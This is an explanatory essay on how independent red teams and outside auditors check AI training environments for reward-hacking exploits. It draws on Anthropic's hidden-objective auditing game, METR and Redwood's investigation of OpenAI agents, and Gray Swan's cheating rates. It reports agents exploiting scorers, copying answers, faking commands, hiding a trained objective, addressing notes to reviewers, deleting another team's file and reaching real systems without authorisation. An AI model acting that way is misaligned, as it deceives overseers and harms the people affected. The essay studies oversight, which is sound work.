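A red team attacks a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A hack agent does this too, but the developer builds it, instructs it and decides what to do with its findings. An independent red team works from outside the developer. Four questions show how independent such a team is:

1. Who pays the team?
2. Who chooses the methods, including which environments the team inspects and what it looks for?
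3. What access does the team get: a finished model, transcripts, or the environments and their scorers?
4. Do the findings go back into the same patching loop?

A team can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. For example, it might refuse all payment but see only the transcripts the developer selected. The fourth question matters even for a team with its own money and full access, because its tests no longer provide an outside measure once the developer has patched against everything the team knows how to find.

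### How a red team becomes another detector

A developer has good reason to patch whatever a red team reports, and to teach its own hack agent the team's methods so that the same faults don't return in the next batch of environments. Xiaomi similarly gave its hack agent examples of known exploits.

Suppose a batch of environments still has 100 exploits when the developer's detectors find nothing more. The red team's established methods find 30 of them and its improvised attacks find a tenth of the other 70, so it reports 37. The developer then adds the established methods to its hack agent. The next batch is otherwise the same, but the hack agent removes the 30 exploits those methods can find before the red team tests it. The red team's established methods now find nothing, and its improvised attacks find 7.

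The red team's reports have fallen by 81%, from 37 to 7, while the number of exploits left for it to find has fallen by only 30%, from 100 to 70. The developer is better off with 30 fewer exploits per batch, but the red team can no longer measure what the hack agent misses with its established methods, only with improvised attacks.

As with a held-out detector, the developer can publish the team's figure before patching what the team found, but each set of methods works only once. For the next batch, the developer needs a different team, or the same team using attacks it has not disclosed.

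### What access is worth

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues), published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a blind auditing game that tested teams with different levels of access. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, which score answers during training in place of people, and to hide that objective. The group trained the model on fictional documents about 52 scoring errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective.

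Four teams who knew none of this had two or three days to investigate:

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | As above, but without one kind of interpretability tool | 10 | Yes |
| 4 (not from Anthropic) | Queries to the model only | Over 70 | No |

The training data seem to have mattered more than the weights, which Team 3 never used. Team 3 got the model to continue sentences written as private notes, and noticed that the continuations kept mentioning reward models. It was about to search the data for "reward models" when another search, for a fictional person's name, turned up the documents. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the data, it couldn't rule out simpler explanations, such as someone having trained each odd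 behaviour directly.

The game can't show how much of Team 4's failure was due to access, because Team 4 was the only outside team and the only one without data, and the teams also differed in size and background. The data also made the task easier than most real audits, since the answer appeared outright in about one document in 10,000.

Zeng and colleagues' KernelBench result isolates the effect of access better, because the same attacker succeeded on the repaired tasks only when it could see the scorer's code. A red team that inspects environments without seeing their scorers could therefore report no exploits when some remain.

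Outsiders who test a model also have to make their tests believable, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A judge model comparing each audit transcript with a real one mistook the audit for the real transcript 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6% when the auditor had to invent these materials. But the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tasks did not change significantly. On this small set of coding tasks, an outsider without the real materials would have reached much the same conclusion about the model.

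### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers examine what its agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model use.

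The investigators chose how to analyse the data, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty passages. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

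The investigators read, or used models to read, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could also question OpenAI's researchers and request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, they also had a second set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which partly overlapped with the first. METR says the return visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, it would have relied on a much narrower sample.

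The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the team had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that a disguised code change was malicious. METR could not rule out deliberate deception, though it found no specific case. An outside team that relies on the developer's model to read transcripts may miss some of the same problems the developer does.

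Over 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had deliberately faked. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but an auditor who works only from transcripts needs a way to check them against records that the agents couldn't alter.

The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's own finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. In one case, an agent used a vulnerability to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received the reward. This finding is the most relevant to patching, but METR and Redwood did not check it. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

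The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted full editorial independence and access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. So although METR refused payment, it still depended on the company, which decides whether to invite investigators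 again.

The findings also went back to OpenAI, whose *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". Sharing the findings can help prevent another attack, but if OpenAI builds the investigators' methods into its own monitoring, the same methods will be a weaker check next time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators embedded at a company could watch training as it happens instead of reconstructing it after an accident. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. How much this helps with training environments depends on the terms of the evaluators' access. If they could examine only finished models, they would learn little about which exploits the training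 had rewarded.

CMLKevin and Sun propose embedding staff in Chinese laboratories to find and fix broken environments, beginning with those that Chinese data vendors supply. They estimate the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction, so even a small team could add a good deal. They say they are on good terms with several laboratories but don't report an agreement with any.

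This team would find exploits and also repair them, so it would be part of the patching loop by design. It could make environments much safer, but somebody else would have to measure what it had missed. CMLKevin and Sun also plan regular public reports on the faults they see. Those reports would help other developers and vendors fix the same faults, but would also make the team's checks easier to prepare for.

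### Tests of finished models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* independently tests models. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing other boundaries. For example, one agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. This definition is broader than exploiting a scorer, so the rates aren't directly comparable with hacking rates in training.

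The models differ greatly. Between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%, Fakti lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, so models from one company can differ almost as much as models from different companies. Small gaps near the bottom mean less. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that would reliably make it cheat is

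$$1-0.05^{1/25}\approx 11\%.$$

Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. But AI companies are also its customers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises its testing to laboratories that want to measure a model's risks before release. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, though apparently not the one for reward hacking. An Nvidia model had one of the worst published results for resisting malicious instructions, with 94.3% of attacks succeeding, which is some evidence against favouritism.

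Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the tracker somewhat like a held-out detector. But the scores are public, and a developer has a commercial reason to lower them. It could lower them by repairing its environments or by training the model to behave well in tests that resemble Gray Swan's.

The tracker can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't inspect training environments. A low rate is also consistent with a developer leaving many exploits open and training the model not to use them, as Xiaomi may have done with its corrected transcripts. Ordinary tests can also miss misbehaviour, as they did with Hacker-Opus when no grader was in view. METR and Redwood didn't inspect training environments either, but Vals AI checked the ones Xiaomi had released.

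### What an outside review costs

METR and Redwood's investigation used about $67,000 of model time per day on site, plus the work of three specialists and the time of the OpenAI employees who assembled data and answered questions. A routine audit of environments should need much less computing than reconstructing an attack by hundreds of agents, but it would still need skilled people, who would also have to sort real exploits from false alarms.

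Time is already short for outside testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and that the computing needed for larger tests is making some benchmarks too expensive to build. The effect of a shorter audit is easy to estimate. Suppose five people each work 40 hours a week, take two hours per environment, and detect an exploit half the time when an environment has one. If they find nothing, then by the rule of three:

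| Time allowed | Environments inspected | Upper bound on the share with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 100 | 6% |
| Three weeks | 300 | 2% |
| Six weeks | 600 | 1% |

Reviewing environments before training delays the run, and reviewing them during training can mean switching some off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an idea of how large the disruption can be, although the reviews it describes were internal. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning.

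During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It returned them to training only after repairs. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a new monitor. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

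An outside team would not necessarily cause a delay this long. Rebuilding software took up much of the April freeze, and a team that inspects a random sample can work while training continues in other environments. But if the team finds a fault that many environments share, the developer must either pause them all or keep rewarding the exploit while it repairs them.

Independent red teams also create confidentiality risks. A team with full access would see scorers that competitors could copy, and unpatched exploits that could end up in a future model's training data. If the team works for several laboratories, it may also unintentionally carry methods from one to another. Restricting what it can take away or publish reduces these risks, but makes its conclusions harder for others to check.

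Outside testing can also cause accidents. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened because a third party had misconfigured its test environment and left internet access open. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests, then asked partners to check their isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the model in real time. A small outside team may struggle to do all of this. A team that only reads an environment's files and scorer avoids most of the danger, but it would miss exploits that appear only when a model runs in the environment.

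### Whether outsiders can add anything

One objection to independent red teams is that internal teams will do this work better. They know how the environments were built, can read every transcript, and are present when something changes. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It discarded three days of training and changed the environments. A team that visited for a week in March could not have caught this in time. The outside team's failure in Anthropic's auditing game also seems to support this objection.

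Much of this advantage comes from access, which the developer can share. Team 3 succeeded in the game using only queries and training data, and an outsider could have had both. METR and Redwood also understood more when OpenAI gave them more transcripts. Direct comparisons of skill are harder to find, because the game had no outside team with full access.

Internal teams also miss problems for reasons that have little to do with skill. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Outside reviewers would have less reason to keep an environment in production, but they could also misjudge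 a warning because they don't know the environment well.

An outside team can be worth hiring even if it is less skilled than the internal one. As with held-out detectors, a less skilled team can find more of what the internal team missed than a more skilled team that shares the internal team's blind spots.
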